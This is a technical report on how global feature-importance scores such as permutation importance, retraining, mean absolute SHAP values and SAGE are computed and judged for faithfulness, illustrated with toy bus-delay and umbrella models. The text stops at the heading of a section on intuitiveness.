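# Faithfulness and intuitiveness in the evaluation of global feature-importance explanations

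## What is a global feature-importance explanation?

A global feature-importance explanation is a list of scores, one for each input, or feature, of a machine-learning model. Each score describes how much the model relies on that feature over a whole dataset. For example, if a bank's model of credit default uses income, age and loan size as features, its global explanation is three numbers. Data scientists compute these scores to debug models, get a sense of what a model has learned and share that with colleagues.

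Nobody can look up the correct scores for an ordinary trained model, so people commonly judge a list of scores by two standards, faithfulness and intuitiveness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, whether or not the model is right about the world. Intuitiveness is how well an explanation fits what people expect or find convincing. Often a list does well on both, but it can do well on one and poorly on the other, especially when features depend on one another, as rain and umbrellas do. Because both standards apply to scores that particular procedures produce, this report describes the procedures first.

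### One prediction or the whole model

The model is a function $f$ that predicts a target $Y$ from features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$. A loss $\ell(f(X), Y)$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error. A better model has a lower average loss.

All the definitions use the same toy example. A model predicts how many minutes late a bus will be from two yes-or-no features, rain and rush hour. The features are independent, and each is true half the time. The model predicts no delay when it is dry, 2 minutes when it rains off-peak, and 6 minutes when it rains at rush hour. Its predictions are exactly right, so the loss is zero. The four combinations of features are equally common, so the average delay is 2 minutes.

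A local explanation covers a single prediction. Suppose the model predicts 6 minutes for a wet rush hour, 4 above the average. A local explanation divides those 4 minutes between rain and rush hour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the output as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the features. A rejected loan applicant wants this kind of explanation, while someone who has to debug the model or decide whether to trust it wants a global one.

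A global explanation loses detail. Rush hour adds 4 minutes to the prediction when it rains and nothing when it is dry, but a global explanation gives rush hour a single score for both cases. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, points out that an importance score does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction, nor does it show thresholds or interactions between features.

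### Shuffling a feature and retraining without it

The oldest of the general-purpose scores is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The analyst takes the trained model, shuffles one column of the data so that the feature's values land in the wrong rows, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

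Here $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature, $X_{-j}$ is all the other features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the same idea model reliance and prefer a ratio to a difference. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on it.

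For the bus, shuffling the rain column gives the wrong weather half the time. At rush hour a wrong value costs an error of 6 minutes, or 36 when squared, so the average penalty there is 18. Off-peak the error is 2 minutes and the average penalty is 2. Rain therefore scores 10, the mean of the two. Rush hour scores 4, since a wrong value costs 16 on wet days and nothing on dry ones. (The ratio version breaks down here, because the original loss is zero.)

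A different procedure drops the feature from the data, trains a new model on what remains and compares the two losses. The literature calls it feature ablation or leave-one-covariate-out, LOCO for short:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$. The best bus model without rain would predict 3 minutes at rush hour and 1 minute otherwise, with squared errors of 9 and 1, so rain scores 5. The best model without rush hour would predict 4 minutes on wet days, and rush hour scores 2. In this example the scores are exactly half the permutation scores, which is a by-product of independent features and a perfect model.

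Fisher and colleagues object that retraining measures how well the training procedure can do without a feature. Its score depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. The difference appears when features overlap. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the extreme case of two perfectly correlated features that both predict the target well. If either one is removed, the new model can use the other, so retraining rates both as unimportant.

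Real data produce the same kind of disagreement in milder form. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, and it explained 90 per cent of the variance on test data. Permutation and retraining both placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six features, but ranked them differently. Both rankings were calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. Permutation can give a high score to a feature that merely shares information with others, while retraining (with models that fit as well as possible) gives importance only to a feature that adds something the others cannot supply.

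A score also does not carry over from one model to the next. Two models can predict equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this effect to arbitrary events in training, such as random starting weights. So a surprising score may accurately describe a model that happened to learn an unusual way of making predictions.

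### Averaging local scores: the mean absolute SHAP value

The most familiar global score is built from local explanations rather than from the loss, which permutation and retraining use. The local explanations come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for explaining single predictions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a feature's SHAP value as the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

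In the earlier wet rush hour example, the expected prediction is 2 minutes when neither feature is known. If rain is revealed first, the expectation rises to 4 minutes, and revealing rush hour raises it to 6, so each feature contributes 2 minutes. If rush hour is revealed first, the expectation rises to 3 minutes, and revealing rain raises it to 6, so rush hour contributes 1 minute and rain contributes 3. Over the two orders, rain contributes an average of 2.5 minutes and rush hour 1.5, which add up to the 4 minutes above average.

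To turn this into a global score, the analyst computes the SHAP values of every row and takes the mean of their absolute values for each feature. With the signs left in, positive and negative values would cancel. Rain's values over the four situations are −1.5, −2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which sum to zero, but their mean absolute value is 2 minutes. For rush hour, the mean absolute value is 1 minute.

In much applied work, "feature importance" refers to a feature's mean absolute attribution. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers about their use of interpretability tools. All ten ranked features by this score somewhere in their workflow, though the interviewers had not set out to study that habit. Scientists also rank features this way. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*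 (2026), a study of the fatty particles that carry drugs into cells, applied the score to three kinds of model and merged the results into a consensus ranking.

Rankings by mean absolute SHAP value are popular more for their convenience than for their theory. Okeson and colleagues call them makeshift because SHAP's designers meant it to explain single predictions, and several of their interviewees knew that a feature that matters enormously for a few rare cases gets a low average. The calculation also doesn't use the target $Y$, so a useless feature gets a high score if it causes large changes in the model's predictions. The score correctly measures the size of those changes, but not whether they make the predictions more accurate. The bus example hides this problem because its model is perfect.

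### SAGE and the Shapley value

Covert and colleagues designed SAGE, Shapley additive global importance, to tie the score back to accuracy and still take account of features that work together. SAGE begins with the question of how well the model does when only some features are available. Let $S$ be the set of known features. The restricted model is the average prediction given their values,

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

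and the value function is the amount by which knowing $S$ reduces the loss, compared with always predicting the model's mean output $f_\varnothing$:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$

For the bus, always predicting the mean of 2 minutes gives an average squared error of 6. Knowing rain alone reduces this to 2, so $v_f(\{\text{rain}\}) = 4$. Knowing rush hour alone reduces it only to 5, so $v_f(\{\text{rush hour}\}) = 1$. Knowing both removes the error entirely, so $v_f(\{\text{rain}, \text{rush hour}\}) = 6$. This is 1 more than the sum of the two separate values, because rush hour matters mainly in combination with rain. We have to choose how to credit the extra 1 to the two features.

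The rule that SAGE uses comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players who earn a sum together should share it when each contributes a different amount depending on who else is present. His solution gives player $i$, out of $d$ players, the amount

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big),$$

where $D$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The last bracket is what $i$ adds to a group that already has the members of $S$. The factor in front is the probability that exactly those members come before $i$ when the players line up in random order. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution on arrival. In SAGE the players are the features and the sum is the reduction in loss.

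With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half:

$$\phi_{\text{rain}} = \tfrac12 (4 - 0) + \tfrac12 (6 - 1) = 4.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{rush hour}} = \tfrac12 (1 - 0) + \tfrac12 (6 - 4) = 1.5.$$

The scores add up to 6, the total reduction in loss, and each feature gets half of the extra 1. Here are the four scores for the same model side by side.

| Score | Rain | Rush hour | Unit |
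|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 10 | 4 | squared minutes |
| Retraining without the feature | 5 | 2 | squared minutes |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2 | 1 | minutes |
| SAGE | 4.5 | 1.5 | squared minutes |

All four scores rank rain first, but the ratio of its importance to that of rush hour ranges from two to three. Even a two-feature model with no noise and no overlap has no single quantity called importance for the methods to get right or wrong. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, call importance inherently subjective and want analysts to define what they mean by it before they estimate it.

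Shapley's rule is the only way of sharing a total that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total (efficiency), players who always contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), a player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy), and the shares of a combined game are the combined shares of its parts (linearity). Covert and colleagues also list monotonicity, by which a player who contributes more to one game than to another gets more from it. These conditions determine the shares once the values $v(S)$ are given, but not how to calculate the model's performance when some features are missing. Sarpong and Commey consider that choice often the most consequential one in any Shapley-based method.

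SAGE itself is an example. A trained model cannot run with blanks in its input, so the unknown features must be filled in. The definition above uses conditional removal, which draws them from their distribution given the values of the known features. That distribution is hard to estimate, so the algorithm that Covert and colleagues provide and use in their experiments relies on marginal removal instead, which draws the unknown features from their own distribution and ignores the known ones. This makes no difference in the bus example, because rain and rush hour are independent. When features depend on one another, the algorithm estimates the Shapley values of a different game from the one in the definition. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the resulting scores align less with the information each feature carries and more with the model's mechanism.

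### Seeing a value and setting it

A third way of filling in the values of withheld features uses causal knowledge. *CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in a variant of SAGE. Understanding this variant requires a few terms from the study of cause and effect.

A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of equations, one for each variable, that generates the variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. Drawing an arrow from each cause to each effect gives the causal graph. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, that people carry umbrellas exactly when it rains, and that a certain bus runs late exactly when it rains. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the SCM is

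$$\text{Rain} := \text{a fair coin toss}, \qquad \text{Umbrellas} := \text{Rain}, \qquad \text{Late} := \text{Rain},$$

and the graph has two arrows, from rain to umbrellas and from rain to lateness. Umbrellas and lateness have no arrow between them. They have a common cause, which makes rain a confounder of the two.

Someone who sees umbrellas outside can be certain that the bus will be late, so $P(\text{Late} = 1 \mid \text{Umbrellas} = 1) = 1$. Now suppose that the city makes everyone carry an umbrella every day. The buses are still late on half the days. The do-operator expresses this second situation as $P(\text{Late} = 1 \mid do(\text{Umbrellas} = 1)) = \tfrac12$. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains the operator as a substitution. The equation Umbrellas := 1 replaces Umbrellas := Rain, which removes the arrow from rain to umbrellas, and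 every other equation stays the same. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) uses a confounder of exactly this form, with both effects copying their cause, to prove that intervening and conditioning differ.

Setting a variable sometimes has the same consequences as seeing it. Rain has no causes in this graph, so there is no incoming arrow to cut, and whether we set rain to 1 or see it, umbrellas are everywhere and the bus is late. The consequences differ when a variable shares a cause with the outcome. Umbrellas and rain have identical columns in any table of past days, so we can't tell from data alone which case applies and must get the causal graph from another source.

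Changing a model's input is also different from intervening in the world. Suppose a model predicts bus lateness by the rule $f = \text{Umbrellas}$ and is right every day. Changing the umbrella input to 1 raises the model's prediction but doesn't make any bus later. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attribution scores with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

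### Looking right and being right

If the umbrella model receives both the rain and umbrella columns but its rule is unchanged, it does not use the rain column. Permutation importance with squared error then gives umbrellas 0.5 and rain 0. These scores describe the model correctly, but they look absurd to anyone who knows how weather and buses work. Under SAGE's conditional definition, knowing either column is as good as knowing both, so by symmetry the two features split the total of 0.25 equally, at 0.125 each. Rain now gets credit, as most people would expect, although changing the rain column can't alter any prediction. Covert and colleagues are aware that their definition can give credit to features the model does not use, and think this may be desirable in some cases.

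Such results can also arise in models trained in the ordinary way. Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 observations in which two features, $X_1$ and its near-copy $X_2$, were unrelated to the target, and trained a linear model with interaction terms on 70 per cent of them. The model explained more than 99 per cent of the variance on test data. It also contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero when the two features have nearly equal values but makes predictions worse once shuffling separates them. Permutation importance therefore rated both features as relevant. An analyst who knew how the data were generated would suspect a bug in the explanation, even though the model does contain the term.

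The developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed used global rankings partly to check that the most important features matched their expectations. For the umbrella model, that check rejects the list that describes the model's rule and accepts the one that credits a column the model ignores. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether a list is right about the model, whether or not it looks right.

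## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a model?

The most common definition comes from natural language processing (NLP). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, their word for intuitiveness, and so they argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

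The definition is hard to apply because it doesn't say what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. The bus model could be a formula or a table of four predictions that a programmer typed in, and both versions would predict the same delay for every input. They are the same model to someone who cares only about inputs and outputs, but not to someone who cares about the internal computation. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition in the literature, but they found many tests, each for some property that its designers thought a good explanation should have. They traced the tests back to three assumptions and left open whether those assumptions are true.

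### The model assumption

The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. In 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a test of this kind on attention weights, numbers inside a language model that people often read as the importance of each word. They trained new models to mimic the original model's predictions while producing different attention weights. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a short decision tree, a related test counts how often the small model and the original make the same prediction.

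The model assumption fails in the umbrella example. If one model predicts lateness from the umbrella column and another predicts it from the rain column, their predictions match on every recorded day, but permutation importance credits only umbrellas for the first model and only rain for the second. Under the model assumption, permutation importance is therefore unfaithful, yet both lists are correct. SAGE's conditional definition splits the credit equally between umbrellas and rain for both models, and it passes the test only because it doesn't distinguish between the models.

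We could repair the assumption by requiring the models to agree on every possible input, including rain without umbrellas. The two models would then be the same function. Any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs would give them the same scores, so only methods that use the model's internals could fail the test.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a test that does not need the assumption. The test uses a set of models that predict about equally well. When two models' explanations rank different features first, it checks whether each model is more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other's. The rain and umbrella models pass because each responds only to its own column.

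### The prediction assumption

The second assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on two very similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if its explanation changes a lot while the input and the prediction hardly change. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such a test is better at refuting a method than confirming it, because one bad pair of inputs is enough to refute it, while confirming it would take a very large number of good pairs.

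Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the assumption can fail. They built a two-stage model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The first stage selects about 20 per cent of the words, and the second stage receives only those words. They could therefore see which words a prediction used without relying on any explanation method. They then replaced a few words in each review with others of similar meaning, searching for the version that most changed the selection without changing the predicted label.

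With 10 per cent of the words replaced, 31.8 per cent of the reviews had a version in which the new selection shared no word with the old one, even counting synonyms as the same word. With 20 per cent replaced, the figure was 50.5 per cent. An explanation that stayed the same for both versions of such a review would be wrong. These figures come from a search for the worst case, so they don't measure how often an ordinary rewording has this effect. They do support the point that sharing a label is weak evidence of shared reasoning, since with two labels even random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

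*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) makes the same objection to robustness tests and proposes nearly the opposite criterion, that a faithful explanation should change when a subtle edit fools the model. Neither criterion is much use for global explanations, since a global list is the same for every input. The nearest equivalent would be testing whether the list stays the same when the dataset changes slightly.

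### The linearity assumption

Lists of importance scores depend most on the third assumption, that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others and that the parts contribute independently. If this is true, we can test a list by erasure. Removing the features with the highest scores should change the prediction, and removing those with the lowest scores should leave it unchanged.

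The bus model violates the assumption because rain and rush hour reduce the loss by 4 and 1 separately, but by 6 together. No two scores can add up correctly in all three cases. SAGE's scores of 4.5 and 1.5 are right for the pair but wrong by 0.5 for each feature alone. So a list of scores can do badly on an erasure test because no list could do well. Jacovi and Goldberg take care not to endorse this assumption in particular.

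### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the two will always diverge on some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". A researcher who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one. They saw paper after paper show that some method was not faithful, and they thought this was unproductive.

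They would rather know when a method is faithful enough to use. That could mean measuring how faithful it is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the inputs. For example, "rush hour adds 4 minutes" is exactly right about the bus model on wet days and wrong on dry ones. Knowing this is more useful than knowing only that the statement is unfaithful.

This argument seems right, but the two authors call for a scale without building one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions (permitted changes to the input) and a tolerance. An explanation is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance. The model's training must also have covered inputs changed in this way. Permutation importance would fail this second condition for the umbrella model, because shuffling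 produces rainy days without umbrellas and the training data contain none.

The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree. However, the definition also depends on the choice of interventions, so two people can disagree about how faithful an explanation is without either having made a mistake. The same happens with the measures researchers use in practice.

### Infidelity

Let $s(x)$ be the score that the model gives to the output in question, such as the probability of the class it predicts for the input $x$, and let $\phi$ be the list of importance scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as

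$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The term $I^\top\phi$ is the change in the model's output that the scores predict, and the expression in square brackets is the actual change. A list with zero infidelity predicts every change correctly.

The bus model predicts a 6-minute delay for a trip in a wet rush hour. Switching rain off lowers the prediction by 6 minutes, switching rush hour off lowers it by 4, and switching both off lowers it by 6. One list of importance scores, A, gives rain 6 and rush hour 4, the effect of switching off each feature alone. Another, B, gives rain 4 and rush hour 2, the Shapley division of the 6-minute difference between this prediction and the one for a dry off-peak trip.

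If $I$ switches off one feature at a time, list A has an infidelity of 0 and list B has an infidelity of 4. If $I$ switches off both features together, list A predicts a change of 10 when the actual change is 6, so its infidelity is 16, while list B has an infidelity of 0. The ranking of the two lists reverses even though the model, the input and the formula stay the same.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the changes are tiny and affect single features, the list with the lowest infidelity is the gradient, the slope of the model's output in each direction. If the changes set single features to zero, the best list is the one produced by removing features one at a time. If the changes remove random groups of features with certain weights, the best list is the Shapley values. (In the last two cases, the result holds after each score in the list is multiplied by the feature's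 value.) Yeh and colleagues see this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. It also means that low infidelity is no reason to prefer one of these methods until somebody has justified the choice of changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations name a set of important features without scoring them. For text, researchers call such a set a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two measures for rationales:

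$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The input $x^R$ contains only the words in the rationale $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains all the others. A low SUFF means that the model's score falls little when the model sees only the rationale, and a high COMP means that the score falls a lot when the rationale is removed. When a method scores words instead of selecting a set, the benchmark takes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn as the rationale and averages the results.

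A measure that either removes a word entirely or keeps it entirely treats all the top-ranked words alike. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) objects that such a measure doesn't fit the idea that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

A rationale that does well on one of the two measures may not do well on the other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a small model that shows this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The model has four features that are either on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. With only two features on, the scores that matter here are 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. Switching off only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively.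 They compared three lists and took the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale.

| List of scores | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | SUFF (low is good) | COMP (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The middle row does better than the bottom row on sufficiency, because the second and third features alone give a score of 7, against 6 for the third and fourth. The bottom row does better on comprehensiveness, because removing the third and fourth features leaves a score of 1, while removing the second and third leaves 5. The top row does best on infidelity, measured by switching off one feature at a time, but worst on the other two measures.

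The model in this example is artificial, but the ERASER results contain similar reversals. DeYoung and colleagues scored words by attention weights, by gradients and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the original model's predictions near one input. On five of the seven datasets, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Some of the gaps were small. On a set of film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, and sufficiency was 0.112 for gradients and 0.097 for attention. LIME scored best on both measures for six of the seven datasets, so the measures don't always conflict.

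Even a single measure involves a choice of how to remove words. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods for a model of film-review sentiment. They changed 20 per cent of the words, following each method's ranking, and recorded the average fall in the model's confidence, where a larger fall is better.

| Method | Delete the words | Replace them with likely alternatives | Blank out the unimportant words |
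|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg, which averages over likely replacements | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE, which blanks out the rest of the sentence | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best when the test alters the text the way the method does. According to Ju and colleagues, such a test uses one explanation method as the standard for another. For example, leave-one-out deletes a single word and records the change, so a test that does the same measures how similar a method is to leave-one-out. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these tests to compare methods quantitatively.

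A 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another. Sarpong and Commey draw the milder conclusion that researchers should use several different measures and report where they disagree. This is more honest than reporting one measure, but it gives readers no guidance on what to do when the measures disagree.

### What the word "faithful" leaves open

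Shanklin and colleagues try to explain the disagreements by taking the measures apart. They write each measure in the form

$$\text{Faith}(e; x) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $e$ is the explanation. The distribution $\nu$ supplies comparisons $\omega$, which are other inputs to set beside $x$. The assessment $\ell$ states how favourable the model's response to each comparison is for the explanation. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight existing measures this way, including the four below.

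| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in the model's score | Mean (of one) |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The same fall, with a minus sign | Mean (of one) |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with a random set of features replaced | Actual fall, paired with the summed scores of the replaced features | Correlation |

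They argue that the variety arises because a statement can be accurate only if it claims something definite, and an explanation alone isn't definite enough. If a bank explains a decision to an applicant with "income and debts", it may mean that the decision depended on these two features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the two were enough to produce the decision, which sufficiency tests. A list of scores may predict what happens when each feature changes, or only rank the features. Requiring faithfulness doesn't determine which reading is right, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. They work this out for the notices that US lenders must send to people who are refused credit.

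A more common view is that the measures all capture the same hidden quantity imperfectly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls them proxies that rest on different assumptions. Researchers need them because they can't observe a model's decision process directly, and the thesis describes validating them as an open problem. If this view is right, better validation should eventually show which measures to trust.

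In the four-feature model, we know every score that the three measures need, so there is no measurement error, yet the measures still disagree. Better validation therefore seems unlikely to resolve this disagreement. It would help when, for instance, two ways of estimating the same infidelity from a sample give different results.

However, Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion follows partly from their choice of measures. All eight compare the model's outputs at different inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. Someone who takes "reasoning process" literally could reply that none of them measures faithfulness, because the formula and the typed-in table of bus delays would get identical results on all eight. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such rival conceptions are possible and limit their conclusion to the measures they studied. Their account works well for faithfulness to a model's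 behaviour, but faithfulness to its inner workings would need other tests.

### From single predictions to global scores

The framework covers only explanations of single predictions, and it excludes tests that retrain the model because those change the model as well as the input. Most of the framework still applies to global importance scores, though using it for them requires some extra choices.

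The comparisons can now be sets of known features, and the model's response can be the value function $v_f(S)$, the reduction in loss from knowing the features in $S$. A list is then faithful if the scores of the features in $S$ add up to roughly $v_f(S)$. Covert and colleagues point out that SAGE values minimise an error of just this kind:

$$\sum_{S} w_{|S|}\,\Big(v_f(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w_k = \frac{d-1}{k\,(d-k)} \binom{d}{k}^{-1}.$$

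The sum runs over all sets of features, and $w_k$ is the weight of a set of $k$ features. This error is a global counterpart of infidelity, and it uses the weights for which Yeh and colleagues showed that the Shapley value is the best list. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the scores must be exactly right for those two sets. In the bus example, rain alone and rush hour alone each have a weight of one half. SAGE's scores of 4.5 and 1.5 miss both values by 0.5, so the total error is 0.25, and no other list that adds up to 6 has a smaller error.

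So by this standard, SAGE is as faithful as a list can be. But if we shuffle one column at a time and compare each score with the rise in loss, the permutation scores of 10 and 4 are exactly right, and SAGE's scores are off by 5.5 and 2.5. As with the local methods, each method is the most faithful on the comparisons that define it. A paper that shows its method scoring best on such a measure may have shown only that the algorithm computes what it should.

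Global scores also require choosing whether the target $Y$ plays a part, as it does in SAGE but not in mean absolute SHAP values, and how to average over the dataset. The rule for filling in missing features matters more than either choice. Suppose someone says that rain is the important feature in the umbrella model, which actually ignores rain. We can define global sufficiency as $v_f(D) - v_f(R)$ and global comprehensiveness as $v_f(D) - v_f(D \setminus R)$, where $D$ is the set of all features. Marginal removal, which ignores the known features when filling in missing ones, gives this explanation the worst possible scores, 0.25 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness. Conditional removal fills in umbrellas using the rain value, so sufficiency is a perfect 0, while comprehensiveness is still 0, the worst possible. Under conditional removal, an explanation that correctly names umbrellas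 gets the same two scores, so these measures rate the right and wrong explanations as equally faithful.

### SAGE's own test

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models. They drew 5,000 random sets of features from each of four datasets and 1,500 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels as features. They trained a new model on each set and recorded how well it performed. They then added up the importance scores of the features in each set and calculated the correlation between these sums and the performance of the retrained models.

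| Method | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | **0.9937** | **0.9815** | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | **0.4868** |
| Permutation importance | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | **0.9571** | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| One-feature models | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | **0.8718** | 0.4865 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

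SAGE came first on three datasets and second on the other two. Its lead over permutation importance was small, never more than 0.003. Retraining without one feature at a time clearly did worst, because it fails when many features overlap. Removing a single pixel from MNIST makes almost no difference to a retrained model, so the method's scores there are mostly noise.

The high correlations may partly reflect the number of features in each set. A larger set has a larger sum of scores and usually supports a better model, so a list that gave every feature the same score would also produce a fairly high correlation. The comparison doesn't include such a list, so we can't say how much of the 0.9937 comes from the size of the set. The low correlations for MNIST are probably due in part to the linearity assumption, because once a few hundred pixels are available, more of them add little to a model's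 performance but keep adding to the sum.

A more basic problem is that the test evaluates explanations with retrained models and never uses the original model, which the explanations are supposed to describe. A retrained model shows what *some* model could learn from a set of features, but the original may have learnt something else. As a result, feature scores computed without the original model can also do well on the test. The third row of the table gives each feature the score of a model trained on that feature alone, and these scores beat SAGE on breast cancer and come within 0.0003 of it on MNIST.

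Covert and colleagues distinguish the two quantities themselves. Alongside $v_f(S)$, the predictive power that a given model gets from $S$, they define a universal predictive power,

$$v(S) = \min_{\hat y} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y, Y)\big] - \min_{g} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(X_S), Y)\big],$$

which compares the best constant prediction $\hat y$ with the best possible model $g$ that uses only the features in $S$. Retraining estimates $v$. The two quantities are equal if the original model is itself the best possible, the loss is of a suitable kind (squared error and cross-entropy both qualify), and conditional removal fills in the missing features. The experiments used marginal removal, so even a perfect model wouldn't guarantee that they are equal.

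We can apply the same test to the umbrella model, which predicts perfectly. A model retrained on either column is also perfect, so $v$ is 0.25 for rain, for umbrellas and for both together, and 0 for neither. Over these four sets, the list that gives each column 0.125 has a correlation of 0.82 with performance. The list that gives everything to umbrellas, the only column the model uses, has a correlation of only 0.58, and so does the list that gives everything to rain. The test therefore gives a higher score to a list that assigns importance to an ignored column than to the correct list, and it can't distinguish the correct list from its exact opposite.

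The retraining experiment is therefore good evidence that SAGE scores track the information in the data, at least when there are few features. It is evidence about the given model only to the extent that the model uses that information as a retrained model would.

Still, there is a reason to retrain. If we remove features without retraining, the model receives inputs unlike any in its training data, and its errors may reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the feature is. DeYoung and colleagues accept that risk and reuse the existing model, while ROAR, a 2019 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, retrains after each removal. A third option is to train the model from the start on inputs with missing parts, as the validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires. This keeps a single model and makes the altered inputs similar to its training data,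 but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

Covert and colleagues also ran a smaller check in which the model stayed fixed. They corrupted one feature in the test data for their trained bank-marketing model, for example by adding one to every month. The model's accuracy fell, and the SAGE value for month was much lower than on clean data. Because they had introduced the fault themselves, they could tell that the score moved in the right direction. They show this result only for SAGE, though, and permutation importance might have revealed the fault just as well.

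## What makes an explanation intuitive, and is that a reason to accept it?

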